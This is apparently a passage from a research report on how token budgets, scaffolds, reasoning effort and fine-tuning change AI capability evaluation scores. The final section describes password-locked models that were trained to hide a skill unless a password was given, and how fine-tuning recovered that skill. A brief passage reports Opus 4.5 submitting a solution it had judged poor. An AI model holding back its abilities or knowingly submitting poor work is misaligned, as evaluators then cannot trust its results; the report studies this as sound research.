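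Feedback helped less on SWE-Bench Pro, where resubmitting added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and HealthBench, McFadyen and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of feedback on whether a model eventually succeeded. Feedback did seem to save time on TerminalBench, where models got 90% of the benefit of resubmitting after five submissions with feedback and 14 without.

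The right figure again depends on whether the user can recognise a correct answer. A programmer can get such feedback by running the tests, but a person with an expert-level question from Humanity's Last Exam usually has nobody to mark the answer. For that person 50% is too high, and even 33% is right only if they can pick the correct answer out of several.

Grading the first or last submission gives lower scores than grading the best, because the first misses every later correction and the last misses any correct answer the model went on to abandon. When the model gets feedback, the last submission doesn't have this problem on tasks graded only as right or wrong, because the attempt stops as soon as the model succeeds.

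Hundreds of submissions also give an error-prone grader many chances to accept a wrong answer. McFadyen and colleagues tested for this by having two stronger models regrade a sample from Humanity's Last Exam. The original grader had accepted only one of 2,186 wrong submissions but rejected 22 of 184 correct ones, so scores on that benchmark are more likely to be slightly too low than too high.

### One long attempt or ten short ones

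An evaluator with 10 million tokens can use them all in one attempt or divide them among ten attempts of 1 million each. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two approaches at each benchmark's largest budget, counting a task as solved if any attempt solved it.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Budget at which ten attempts overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | about 23,000 tokens |
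| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23 to 30 million |

Fresh attempts raise scores a lot on questions that need no tools, even at small budgets. On the other three benchmarks, the model has to explore files or run code before it can make progress, and an attempt with a tenth of the budget may end during this early work. On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the budget, apparently because they use long attempts better.

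On HealthBench, the score was flat from 16,000 tokens onwards, but ten fresh attempts raised it by 28 points. The plateau was therefore specific to one way of using the tokens, and an evaluator who saw only that curve could have wrongly concluded that more compute would not help.

Part of those 28 points may be grading error, however. For this comparison, McFadyen and colleagues counted a HealthBench answer as a success if it scored above 0.38, the median. Where the two stronger graders agreed, the original grader's marks differed from theirs with a standard deviation of 0.24, which is large compared with that threshold. The comparison keeps the best of ten answers, and the highest of ten noisy marks is more likely to be one that the grader set too high. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the grader's errors cancel out because they went equally in both directions, but this is true of an average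 and not of the best of ten. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam does not have this problem, because its grader almost never accepted a wrong answer.

### Cyber tasks at 50 and 100 million tokens

The longest runs were in the cyber evaluations. In the March experiment AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns on its own private tasks. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

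AISI found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of tokens added about the same number of points. The rise looks steady on a chart with a logarithmic axis, but the number of tokens needed grows quickly. If a doubling adds 5 points, going from 40% to 60% takes four doublings, or 16 times the tokens. The curve has to bend before it reaches 100%, but the straight-line trend doesn't show whether that will happen at 65% or at 95%.

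An attempt at AISI's limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, while some of Irregular's hardest challenges cost close to $100. These costs add up because an evaluation needs many tasks and several attempts at each. AISI warns that its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to determine the true success rates, and that the curves and plateaus could change with more data.

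Irregular proposes judging budgets by cost per success, meaning the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is very high at tiny budgets, where almost nothing succeeds. It falls as successes come in, then rises again once the extra tokens go mainly to attempts that will fail anyway. AISI suggests looking for the budget where it is lowest. That budget is a sensible guide to what an economical user would spend, but it doesn't show how much a determined user could achieve. Suppose ten attempts at $10 each produce two successes, and ten at $40 each produce four. Cost per success doubles from $50 to $100, but the model also succeeds twice as often, and someone who badly wants one success may be willing to pay for the larger budget.

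AISI's longest test is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. McFadyen and colleagues used results from five models, each with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Three were still making progress at that limit. The other two had levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, seems to have got as far as it could, while Mythos Preview probably levelled off because it was already completing most of the steps. According to AISI, no model completed all 32 steps with a budget below 30 million tokens. A test capped at 10 million would therefore have recorded no completions, even for models that could finish with more.

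### Why fixed budgets cut off the longest tasks first

To look for a general pattern behind such cases, AISI examined 78 of its cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. For each task, it compared the fewest tokens any model had used to succeed with the time a skilled person would need. Longer tasks tended to take more tokens, with a good deal of scatter. Because these were the lowest token counts among successful attempts, AISI thinks they reflect the work in the task and not just inefficient models.

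AISI roughly estimates that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. It fits a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0, but doesn't say which quantity is raised to that power. The round figures grow faster than human time, so they are best read as orders of magnitude. They are consistent with another result AISI mentions, from MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. A recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on MirrorCode work that would take a human engineer weeks.

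A single token budget for all tasks therefore gives short tasks more than they need and long tasks too little. For example, a model might need 1, 4 and 20 million tokens for tasks that take a person one, four and twenty hours. With a limit of 5 million tokens, it could do the first two but not the third. It would then appear to reach the limit of its ability somewhere between four and twenty hours, even though it failed the third task only because the budget was too small.

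Too small a compute budget distorts the time horizon, one of the most widely used summaries of AI capability. The 80% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with 80% probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Evaluators estimate it by fitting a curve to the model's success rates on tasks of different lengths and finding where the curve crosses 80%. When the budget runs out before the model can finish the longest tasks, the curve drops too early and the estimated horizon is too short.

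AISI calculated the effect of token limits on its cyber suite by taking the long runs and counting only the successes that came before a given number of tokens. One recent model's 80% horizon was about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours at 50 million. For the most capable models, the same increase raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. Telling the models about the smaller limit in advance might have narrowed the gap a little.

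In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which relies mainly on software tasks, each model gets six attempts per task under token and time limits, and staff check afterwards whether it had enough tokens. This guards against the most basic error, giving a model too few tokens, but the tasks themselves also limit what METR can measure. Since May 2026, METR has warned that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

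### Why the measured rate of progress depends on the budget

A larger budget lengthens newer models' horizons by a larger factor than older models', so it makes the trend steeper as well as higher. For example, two hypothetical models released six months apart might have horizons of one hour and two hours at a small budget, which is one doubling in six months. At a large budget, the older model might reach two hours and the newer one eight, which is two doublings in the same six months, so progress would seem twice as fast.

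AISI had earlier estimated, using 2.5 million tokens per task, that the horizon on its cyber tasks doubled every 4.7 months. For models released in the year before the July post, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the 4.7-month trend were steeper by that much, the horizon would double about every 2.9 months.

McFadyen and colleagues compared older and newer models task by task and found that most of the improvement came from solving more tasks and solving them more consistently. From the oldest model to the newest, the share of tasks solved in at least two attempts rose by about 63 percentage points on FrontierMath and 49 on the cyber suite, but by less than 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. On the cyber tasks that they could solve, the newest models needed about a quarter of the output tokens that the oldest did, but there was no clear reduction on FrontierMath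 or Humanity's Last Exam.

AISI notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, though the averages don't show this. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a new model will complete every task its predecessor completed at the same budget.

Both slopes are correct, but for people with different amounts to spend. AISI points out that prohibitive budgets become affordable when the price per token falls, so someone who can afford only the smaller budget today may later reach the larger one without spending more.

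### Compute beyond the amounts used in training

Whether a model's scores keep rising with more compute may depend on how the developer trained it. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman's (2026) essay for the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes two situations. Suppose a model used at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning per problem during training. In the first situation, extra tokens stop helping beyond about 100,000. In the second, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation, performance keeps improving at a million tokens or more.

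He thinks the early reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, were in the first situation. He thinks developers began to master the second only in the year before his essay, and perhaps only in some domains. That would fit AISI's observation that larger budgets began to raise scores in about November 2025.

Because one extremely long training task could hide the effect, Tillman sets the reference point, N, so that 99% of all training compute went to tasks that used no more than N operations each. Say a developer trains a model on ten million tasks that use 10¹⁷ operations each and one that uses 10²¹. The long task takes about 0.1% of the total compute, so N stays at 10¹⁷, and a model that still improves at 10²¹ operations is extrapolating by a factor of 10,000.

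Tillman describes the strength of the effect with two numbers. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope, *p*, compares the gains beyond N with what the earlier part of the curve would predict. If *f* is a curve fitted to performance below N, then *p* is the number that makes

actual performance at C = *f*(N) + *p* · [*f*(C) − *f*(N)]

for an amount of compute C greater than N. If a model scores 40% at N, the fitted curve predicts 50% at ten times N, and the model really scores 46%, then *p* is 0.6. Extra compute still helps, at 60% of the earlier rate. A *p* of zero means that it has stopped helping altogether.

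The first situation is much easier for an evaluator. The curve levels off somewhere near the length of the longest attempts in training, so a test that goes a little further will find the plateau. With compute extrapolation, the curve may not level off within any practical budget. Tillman suspects that in many cases the ceiling is absent or thousands of times N, and he expects it to rise as models get better at managing their own records and working in groups. He concludes that compute extrapolation makes testing for dangerous capabilities much harder.

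Other evidence also suggests that skill at using extra tokens is partly separate from a model's other strengths. OpenAI published figures on how well 13 of its models, before any later training, predict text from a fixed sample of its own code. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's estimate that prediction errors have fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in the years before. Two broad benchmark indexes show no matching jump. On 5 December three METR researchers offered the possible explanation that models also differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens. Because the indexes let models use tokens flexibly, progress in that skill can raise scores even when text prediction barely changes, and OpenAI's models have differed over time in their balance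 of the two. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a type of note that gets less review than its reports.

None of the budget experiments tests Tillman's idea directly, because his definition requires a comparison with training, while AISI and McFadyen et al. compare their budgets with those of earlier evaluations. If a model's score is still rising at 50 million tokens, the model may be extrapolating far beyond its training, or it may have trained on tasks of that length and be about to level off. Developers can tell which is true because they know how much compute the model used per training task, but outside evaluators generally don't have that information.

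## Do better scaffolds, more tools and more reasoning always raise scores?

A larger token budget lets the model work for longer without changing the set-up, whereas a new scaffold, an extra tool or a higher reasoning effort changes how the model works at every step. A change that helps with one task can lower scores on another. Evaluators have reported large gains, no detectable change and drops in score. Several of the drops were measured on only a few tasks, so they need to be checked against chance variation.

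### METR's 2024 experiment

In 2024 METR measured how much its own engineering could improve a model after the developer had finished it. It assembled 195 fairly easy tasks, such as small programming jobs, server repairs and research questions, and ran versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on them in increasingly complex scaffolds. The basic scaffold had a short prompt and let the model run Python code and operating system commands. Later ones added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. In the most complex one, the model proposed eight possible actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked one.

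The raw version of GPT-4, trained only to predict text, completed 5% of the tasks in the basic scaffold. The June 2023 release, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions and use tools, completed 30% in the same scaffold and 38% in METR's most elaborate one. The 30% and 38% figures each have a margin of error of 6 points, and METR found that the difference between them was not statistically significant.

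Two publicly available scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with the LangChain toolkit, did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model. METR took this as a sign that small differences in prompting or scaffolding can easily lower a score by accident.

METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to raise a model's performance dramatically once the developer has trained it well for this kind of work. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so that model's 5% score is probably too low and the measured gain from OpenAI's training is probably too large. It could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited public service and left many obvious techniques untried, and it expected that substantial improvement was still possible.

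### Newer comparisons

METR has since found much the same with models newer than GPT-4. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares two commercial coding scaffolds, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with the two METR normally uses, ReAct and Triframe. Anthropic and OpenAI each tune their scaffold to their own models. METR's version of ReAct is a plain loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. Triframe prompts the model for advice before each action, generates several candidate actions and has the model rate them.

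METR measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and ReAct, and of GPT-5 in Codex and Triframe. It then resampled the results many times to see how often the ranking would change. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which favors METR's scaffold, but the difference is not statistically significant. To test whether Claude Code needed more tokens, METR raised its budget from 8 million to 32 million, but the estimate barely changed.

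Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found much larger differences. GAIA is a set of assistant tasks that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models on 139 of its questions, up to three times each, in three scaffolds: ReAct, Planner-Actor-Rater and planner-then-executor. In Planner-Actor-Rater, the model takes turns planning, doing and reviewing the work. In planner-then-executor, it writes a complete plan without tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in Planner-Actor-Rater.

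A software fault crashed many of the Anthropic models' runs, mostly in the two planning scaffolds, and that 28-point gap excludes those runs. If they count as failures, the gap is 14 points. Excluding them could inflate the planning scaffolds' scores if runs on harder questions crashed more often, so the true gap may lie somewhere in between. ReAct also had different tools. It had a full web browser instead of the planning scaffolds' search tool, and it lacked their text editor. Both planning scaffolds clearly beat ReAct for Opus once the crashed runs were excluded, so the tools they shared may explain part of the gain.

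The same fault caused most of an apparent drop in Opus's scores on the easier questions, which were up to 13 points lower with a planning scaffold than with ReAct. Without the crashed runs, the largest difference between scaffolds was 3 points.

Starace's results show that a scaffold can greatly lower one model's score and still be the best choice for another. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, scored 22.6% on the easier questions with planner-then-executor, about 23 points below its score with its best scaffold. The confidence interval did not overlap with those for the other two scaffolds. Different tools can't explain the drop, because Planner-Actor-Rater had the same ones. Yet planner-then-executor also gave the best result of any combination on the harder questions, 86% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

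Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. With crashed runs excluded, the gap between the best and worst scaffold on the easier questions did shrink across the three Anthropic models, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so evaluators can't count on scaffolds mattering less as models improve.

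### When more tools lower the score

The Chinese developer DeepSeek tested one of its models in eight scaffold configurations, with the same weights, sampling settings and tasks each time. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives these scores, among others, on two coding benchmarks.

| Scaffold | Tools | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE | one command-line tool | 74.2% | 90.3% |
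| DeepSeek Harness, Minimal | one command-line tool | 72.6% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek Harness, Standard | 26 tools | 70.5% | 85.8% |
| DeepSeek Harness, PTC | programs that call 24 tools | 67.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Code | its own full set | 69.8% | 88.0% |

The two scaffolds with a single tool did best on both benchmarks. DeepSeek-AI also tested four versions of Claude Code, whose scores varied by 1.4 points on DeepSWE and 1.1 on Terminal-Bench. This is a rough guide to how much scores vary when little of importance changes. The Standard mode's 2.1-point loss on DeepSWE could therefore well be noise, but its 4.8-point loss on Terminal-Bench probably isn't.

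A command line is a general tool that lets a model search files, edit them and run programs. The other tools mostly offer more convenient ways to do the same things, and their descriptions take up space in the model's context. DeepSeek-AI ran Terminal-Bench without network access, so the Standard mode's web search and page-fetching tools could not have helped. The modes may also differ in their prompts, so the number of tools may not be the whole explanation.

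Naptime, by contrast, greatly raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by adding tools, but the model had started with none. The first tool that lets a model run code and see the result can make a task possible, while a twenty-sixth tool may only add another option to choose from.

### What the scaffold lets the model remember

Some of the largest recent score differences come from how a scaffold handles the model's record of its work. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The score depends on how few actions the model needs compared with human players. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 13.3% on the public games in the official scaffold, although it had solved open problems in mathematics.

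OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of this to two features of the scaffold. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only its past moves and some brief notes, so the model had to work out each game afresh at every move. It also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

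OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries. The score rose to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. The changes only stopped the scaffold from discarding what the model had already worked out, without giving it any hints about the games.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, responded that official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons between companies fair. ARC Prize has since decided to publish results with and without those settings. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard scaffold and 99.9% in one that preserves its reasoning and summarises long records.

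Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to reach 100%, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November. That run also used the adapted set-up. In the standard set-up, the model scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

The standard score shows how models compare when they all have only the same plain interface and their own visible notes. The adapted score is closer to what a customer would get, because OpenAI's own products keep the reasoning and summarise long records. Evaluators need the adapted score to judge whether a model can do something at all, and without it they would have badly underestimated both Astra models.

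### Raising the reasoning effort

ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra at each of its reasoning effort settings.

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Adapted scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the standard scaffold, a little reasoning halved the score, from 35.2% with none to 17.5%, and more reasoning then raised it well above 35.2%. ARC Prize doesn't explain the dip or give error bars, but the dip is large. The standard scaffold carries forward only the model's visible notes, so one possible cause is that with reasoning switched off, the model does more of its thinking in those notes and can reread it later. The adapted scaffold has no such dip, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Its scores all lie within about 3 points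 of one another, so the small drop after "high" means little.

Another apparent dip comes from a test of skills used to find security flaws. In *SWE-Test*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave models the source code of a real program and asked for an input that would make the program run a particular branch of its code. They tested GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 60 tasks at three effort settings. In one version the model could check how close each input came to the target branch, and in the other it got no feedback.

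| Reasoning effort | Passes without feedback | Passes with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| low | 4 of 60 (6.7%) | 15 of 60 (25.0%) |
| medium | 2 of 60 (3.3%) | 17 of 60 (28.3%) |
| high | 11 of 60 (18.3%) | 23 of 60 (38.3%) |

The fall from 6.7% to 3.3% is a difference of two tasks. If low and medium effort were equally good, a difference at least that large would occur about 68% of the time, by Fisher's exact test with the attempts treated as independent. The rise from 2 passes to 11 is less likely to be chance, at about 1.6% on the same test, but it compares the lowest result with the highest. For the rise from 4 passes to 11, the figure is nearly 10%. The steady rise with feedback, from 15 passes to 23, isn't statistically significant either. The experiment offers only moderate evidence that more reasoning helped GLM-5.1, and no real evidence that it hurt.

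DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has a finer effort control, which DeepSeek-AI tested at values from 25 to 100. Increasing it from 25 to 100 raised the average score on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3%, and no test's score fell as effort increased. On MathArena Apex, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the score rose from 25.3% to 65.6%.

Coding scores rose less steadily. DeepSeek-AI tested three scaffolds on two coding benchmarks. The highest setting generally scored better than the lowest, for example 74.2% against 66.0% on DeepSWE, but in most of the six combinations scores levelled off or dipped at intermediate settings. Elsewhere in the report, DeepSeek-AI describes the gains on software tasks as monotonic, meaning that they never reverse. The dips appear only on a chart, and DeepSeek-AI doesn't say whether they are larger than chance would produce. The model used more tokens at each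 higher setting in all six combinations, but some of this extra work made little difference to the score.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on the failures of AI agents, cites a result from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in the majority of runs. This is good evidence that extra reasoning did not reliably help the agents tested there. It is weaker evidence that reasoning did harm, because if effort made no difference, accuracy would still fall in about half of the comparisons by chance.

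### How a scaffold can get in the way

The ARC-AGI-3 scaffold lowered scores by deleting information. Dividing up a task can also lower them. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports 60,112 scored evaluations of six models, on tests that included BBQ, a set of questions about social bias. One scaffold, map-reduce, splits a prompt into parts, gives each to a separate worker and merges the replies. It lowered the average score by 7.3 points (confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), so chance is not a plausible explanation.

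Gringras found that the splitting step usually dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions. In a sample of 150 prompts, 75 had options before the split, but at most five still had them at any worker's position. The workers therefore answered open questions, and the merging step had to convert their replies into one of the options. These were safety tests, not capability tests, but losing the options would affect any multiple-choice exam.

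The other two scaffolds, ReAct and one with several cooperating agents, scored within 2 points of plain prompting on average. But averages can hide large effects on individual models. On questions that test whether a model tells users what they want to hear, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

A scaffold can also lead a model to make more tool calls without solving more tasks. In SWE-Test, Kimi-K2.6 typically made 242.5 tool calls per task in Terminus 2, a neutral scaffold, and passed 3.7% of tasks. In Kimi Code, its own developer's scaffold, it typically made 68 and passed 16.7%. Starace saw a similar pattern on GAIA's harder questions. ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, while both planning scaffolds averaged fewer than 9. After a tool error, ReAct still reached the right answer 38% of the time, compared with 57% for Planner-Actor-Rater.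 A high number of tool calls is therefore weak evidence that the elicitation is working.

Longer reasoning creates a related problem because the model has to keep track of everything it writes. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a study of ten agents in which extra reasoning stopped helping once the agent's working memory was full, a limit termed a "context ceiling" in the study. McFadyen and colleagues' results suggest that newer models reach such limits much later, but a scaffold that manages the record badly can cause a model to reach them sooner.

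Planning can also hurt performance. A plan written before the model has looked at the files or tried a search may rest on wrong guesses. METR describes a run in which Opus 4.5, working in Claude Code, made a four-step plan and identified its solution as poor only at the last step. It submitted the solution anyway instead of going back. METR suggests that the model may have a strong tendency to tick items off a list and may avoid unticking them.

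When several agents work together, each also has to know what the others have done. DeepSeek-AI addressed this by rewarding its model during training for delegating work, communicating and avoiding unnecessary delays. On ProgramBench, where models rebuild programs from scratch, a team of agents almost completely succeeded in 30.0% of runs within eight hours, compared with 20.4% for one agent. The comparison held time constant but not tokens, and a team can use far more tokens in eight hours than one agent can. DeepSeek-AI calls the results preliminary and compares only the strongest single-agent and multi-agent configurations.

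How well a scaffold works depends partly on the model's training, because models tend to work best in conditions like those they were trained in. METR noticed that GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, even though METR's tests have no user. Codex is designed mostly for working alongside a person. OpenAI recommends testing its models with the settings it uses in training and in its products.

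But a model doesn't always score highest in its own developer's scaffold. In SWE-Test's feedback version, Kimi-K2.6 passed 35.0% of tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code, about twice its score in its developer's Kimi Code. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max passed 30.0% in Claude Code and 13.3% in Alibaba's own Qwen Coder. Chance would rarely produce differences this large, which were 11 and 10 tasks out of 60.

### Why more votes can lower the average

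A simple calculation shows how a method can raise scores at first and then lower them, even when the scaffold has no flaw. Suppose every task has two possible answers, the model attempts each task several times, and the scaffold submits the more common answer. Each attempt is right with probability *p* = 0.85 on half of the tasks and *p* = 0.4 on the other half.

With three votes, the majority is right if all three attempts are right or exactly two are. The probability of that is

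*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

This is 0.939 for *p* = 0.85 and 0.352 for *p* = 0.4. Compared with a single attempt, three votes change the probability of success by *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1), which is positive when *p* is above one half and negative when it is below. Voting makes the model more likely to give the answer it already favours, whether or not that answer is right.

| Votes | Tasks with *p* = 0.85 | Tasks with *p* = 0.4 | Average |
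|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 40.0% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 35.2% | 64.6% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 31.7% | 64.5% |
| 11 | 99.7% | 24.7% | 62.2% |
| 21 | 100.0% | 17.4% | 58.7% |
| 101 | 100.0% | 2.1% | 51.0% |

The average rises at first because the easier tasks gain more than the harder ones lose. By five votes the easier tasks are nearly at 100%, but the harder ones keep falling. As the number of votes grows, the average approaches 50%, well below the score with one vote. An evaluator who compared only one vote with three would conclude that voting helps and might expect a hundred votes to help more.

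The model hasn't lost any ability. At least one of its eleven attempts is right on 99.8% of the tasks, but on most of the harder ones the vote selects a wrong answer. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a similar weakness in real agents as a "verification gap", in which an agent produces several attempts but can't reliably tell which solved the task. A scaffold that can test the answers, for example by running the code, avoids the problem.

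The result depends partly on there being only two possible answers. When wrong answers vary, a correct answer that comes up 40% of the time may still be the most common, so voting helps. Voting hurts on tasks where the model makes one particular mistake more often than it gets the answer right.

### Do evaluators' scaffolds lag behind commercial ones?

If a new scaffold does worse, the evaluator can keep the old result, so the capability estimate need not fall. The greater risk is that nobody tries the scaffold that would have done best. Critics of independent evaluations argue that this is likely, because companies such as Anthropic and Cursor have put far more work into their coding products than a small evaluation team can. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models in its main time-horizon paper, and less on the others.

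METR replies that, besides the comparison with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, it had tried Claude Code with two earlier Claude models and Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and saw no major improvement over its own scaffolds in any of these trials. It doesn't find this surprising, because the commercial products are mainly for interactive use, with a person checking the work, while its test agents have to finish alone. DeepSeek-AI also saw no advantage from Claude Code, which scored lower than a scaffold with one command-line tool on both coding benchmarks.

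Another, more general reason to expect a small gap in coding is that developers now train their models heavily on coding tasks, including how to use tools and recover from errors. Models can therefore already do much of what they once needed a clever scaffold for. Improvements to METR's own scaffold in 2024 added far less than OpenAI's training had.

METR's comparisons may not be precise enough to settle the matter. In the discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a critique of the time-horizon estimates, a commenter who appears to work at METR agrees that the confidence intervals are large and that there are too few long tasks. Comparing two scaffolds on the same tasks removes some of this uncertainty but could still miss a moderate advantage for one of them. METR says that its adapted versions of Claude Code and Codex are rough, and that minor changes, such as a prompt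 telling the agent not to give up early, might moderately improve performance. It also tested Codex with GPT-5 rather than with the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI made for Codex, though it doubts that this version would more than double the time horizon.

SWE-Test gives the strongest evidence on the critics' side. Shi and colleagues ran five models in both Claude Code and the neutral Terminus 2, with feedback. The average pass rate was 33.0% in Claude Code and 7.2% in Terminus 2, and all five models did better in Claude Code. Some of the Terminus 2 results come from fewer than 60 valid attempts, but the gap is too large and consistent to be explained by the small samples. Testing these models only in Terminus 2 would have missed most of what they could do.

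SWE-Test shows that a general-purpose scaffold may not be good enough, even for work with code. It doesn't show that METR's estimates are too low, because Terminus 2 is not METR's scaffold. The evidence for a small gap is strongest for the kind of self-contained software task that METR and DeepSeek-AI used. It is much weaker for unfamiliar games and web research, where the ARC-AGI-3 and GAIA results moved by tens of points, and for harmful tasks that developers have little reason to train their models to do well.

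Starace recommends running at least one alternative scaffold on every benchmark, which takes little work compared with building the benchmark. A large gap between the two scores shows that the estimate depends heavily on the scaffold, but similar scores don't rule out a fault that both scaffolds share. For example, two scaffolds that both discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move could have produced similar scores that were far too low.

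## Does fine-tuning bring out ability that prompting misses?

Prompts, tools and scaffolds leave a model's weights unchanged. If a model has learned in training to answer some kind of question badly, evaluators can try many set-ups without changing that behaviour. Fine-tuning can change it directly because it changes the weights. In experiments on models with a known hidden skill, fine-tuning has often recovered most of that skill, sometimes from a single worked example. But it can also teach the model something new, which makes the score harder to interpret, and it fails under some fairly ordinary conditions.

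### Two ways to fine-tune

Supervised fine-tuning needs demonstrations, which are tasks paired with good answers. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability the model gives to each token of the good answer. It usually goes over the same demonstrations many times.

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score answers. The model attempts each task several times, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the higher-scoring attempts.

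Fine-tuning on a few demonstrations can be enough to bring out a skill the model already has. A language model has learned from text by experts, beginners and people who were guessing, so it can answer the same question in many ways. If it can already answer a chemistry question as an expert would, training only has to make it do so consistently, but a handful of demonstrations won't teach it chemistry it has never learned.

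### The password-locked models

Fine-tuning results on an ordinary model are hard to judge because nobody knows how much skill the model has. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by hiding a skill they could measure. They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password measured the hidden skill, which they tried to recover by fine-tuning without the password.

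The models were small even for 2024, with about 7 billion weights, and most of them imitated a model with 1 billion. The tasks were writing code, solving math problems, explaining the mistake in some code, and answering multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark.

On tasks that required a long written answer, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a full written answer gives the model more information than a single letter does and is harder to memorise.

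Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others. When a model was locked on both code and mathematics, training on one restored the other, in some cases even when each had its own password. On MMLU, the transfer varied by subject.

Poor demonstrations were much less effective. When the answers came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that was often wrong, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often remained far below their own level with the password, however many demonstrations they received. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions from evaluations such as Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which elicited dangerous skills by fine-tuning on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

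Correct demonstrations can also fail to bring out a model's full ability if the model can't imitate them closely. On the task of explaining mistakes in code, training on reference answers never raised performance to the level the model reached with the password, but training on answers in the strong model's own style came very close.

Greenblatt and colleagues then tried reinforcement learning, for cases where evaluators can recognise a good answer but can't write one. In the simplest version, they had the model make 640 attempts, trained it on the best 64, and ran this cycle 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden skill in writing code and explaining mistakes. It did worse on mathematics because the locked model was imitating a 1-billion-weight model that solved few problems, which left little success to reinforce. A short round of supervised training on medium-quality demonstrations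 beforehand often helped.

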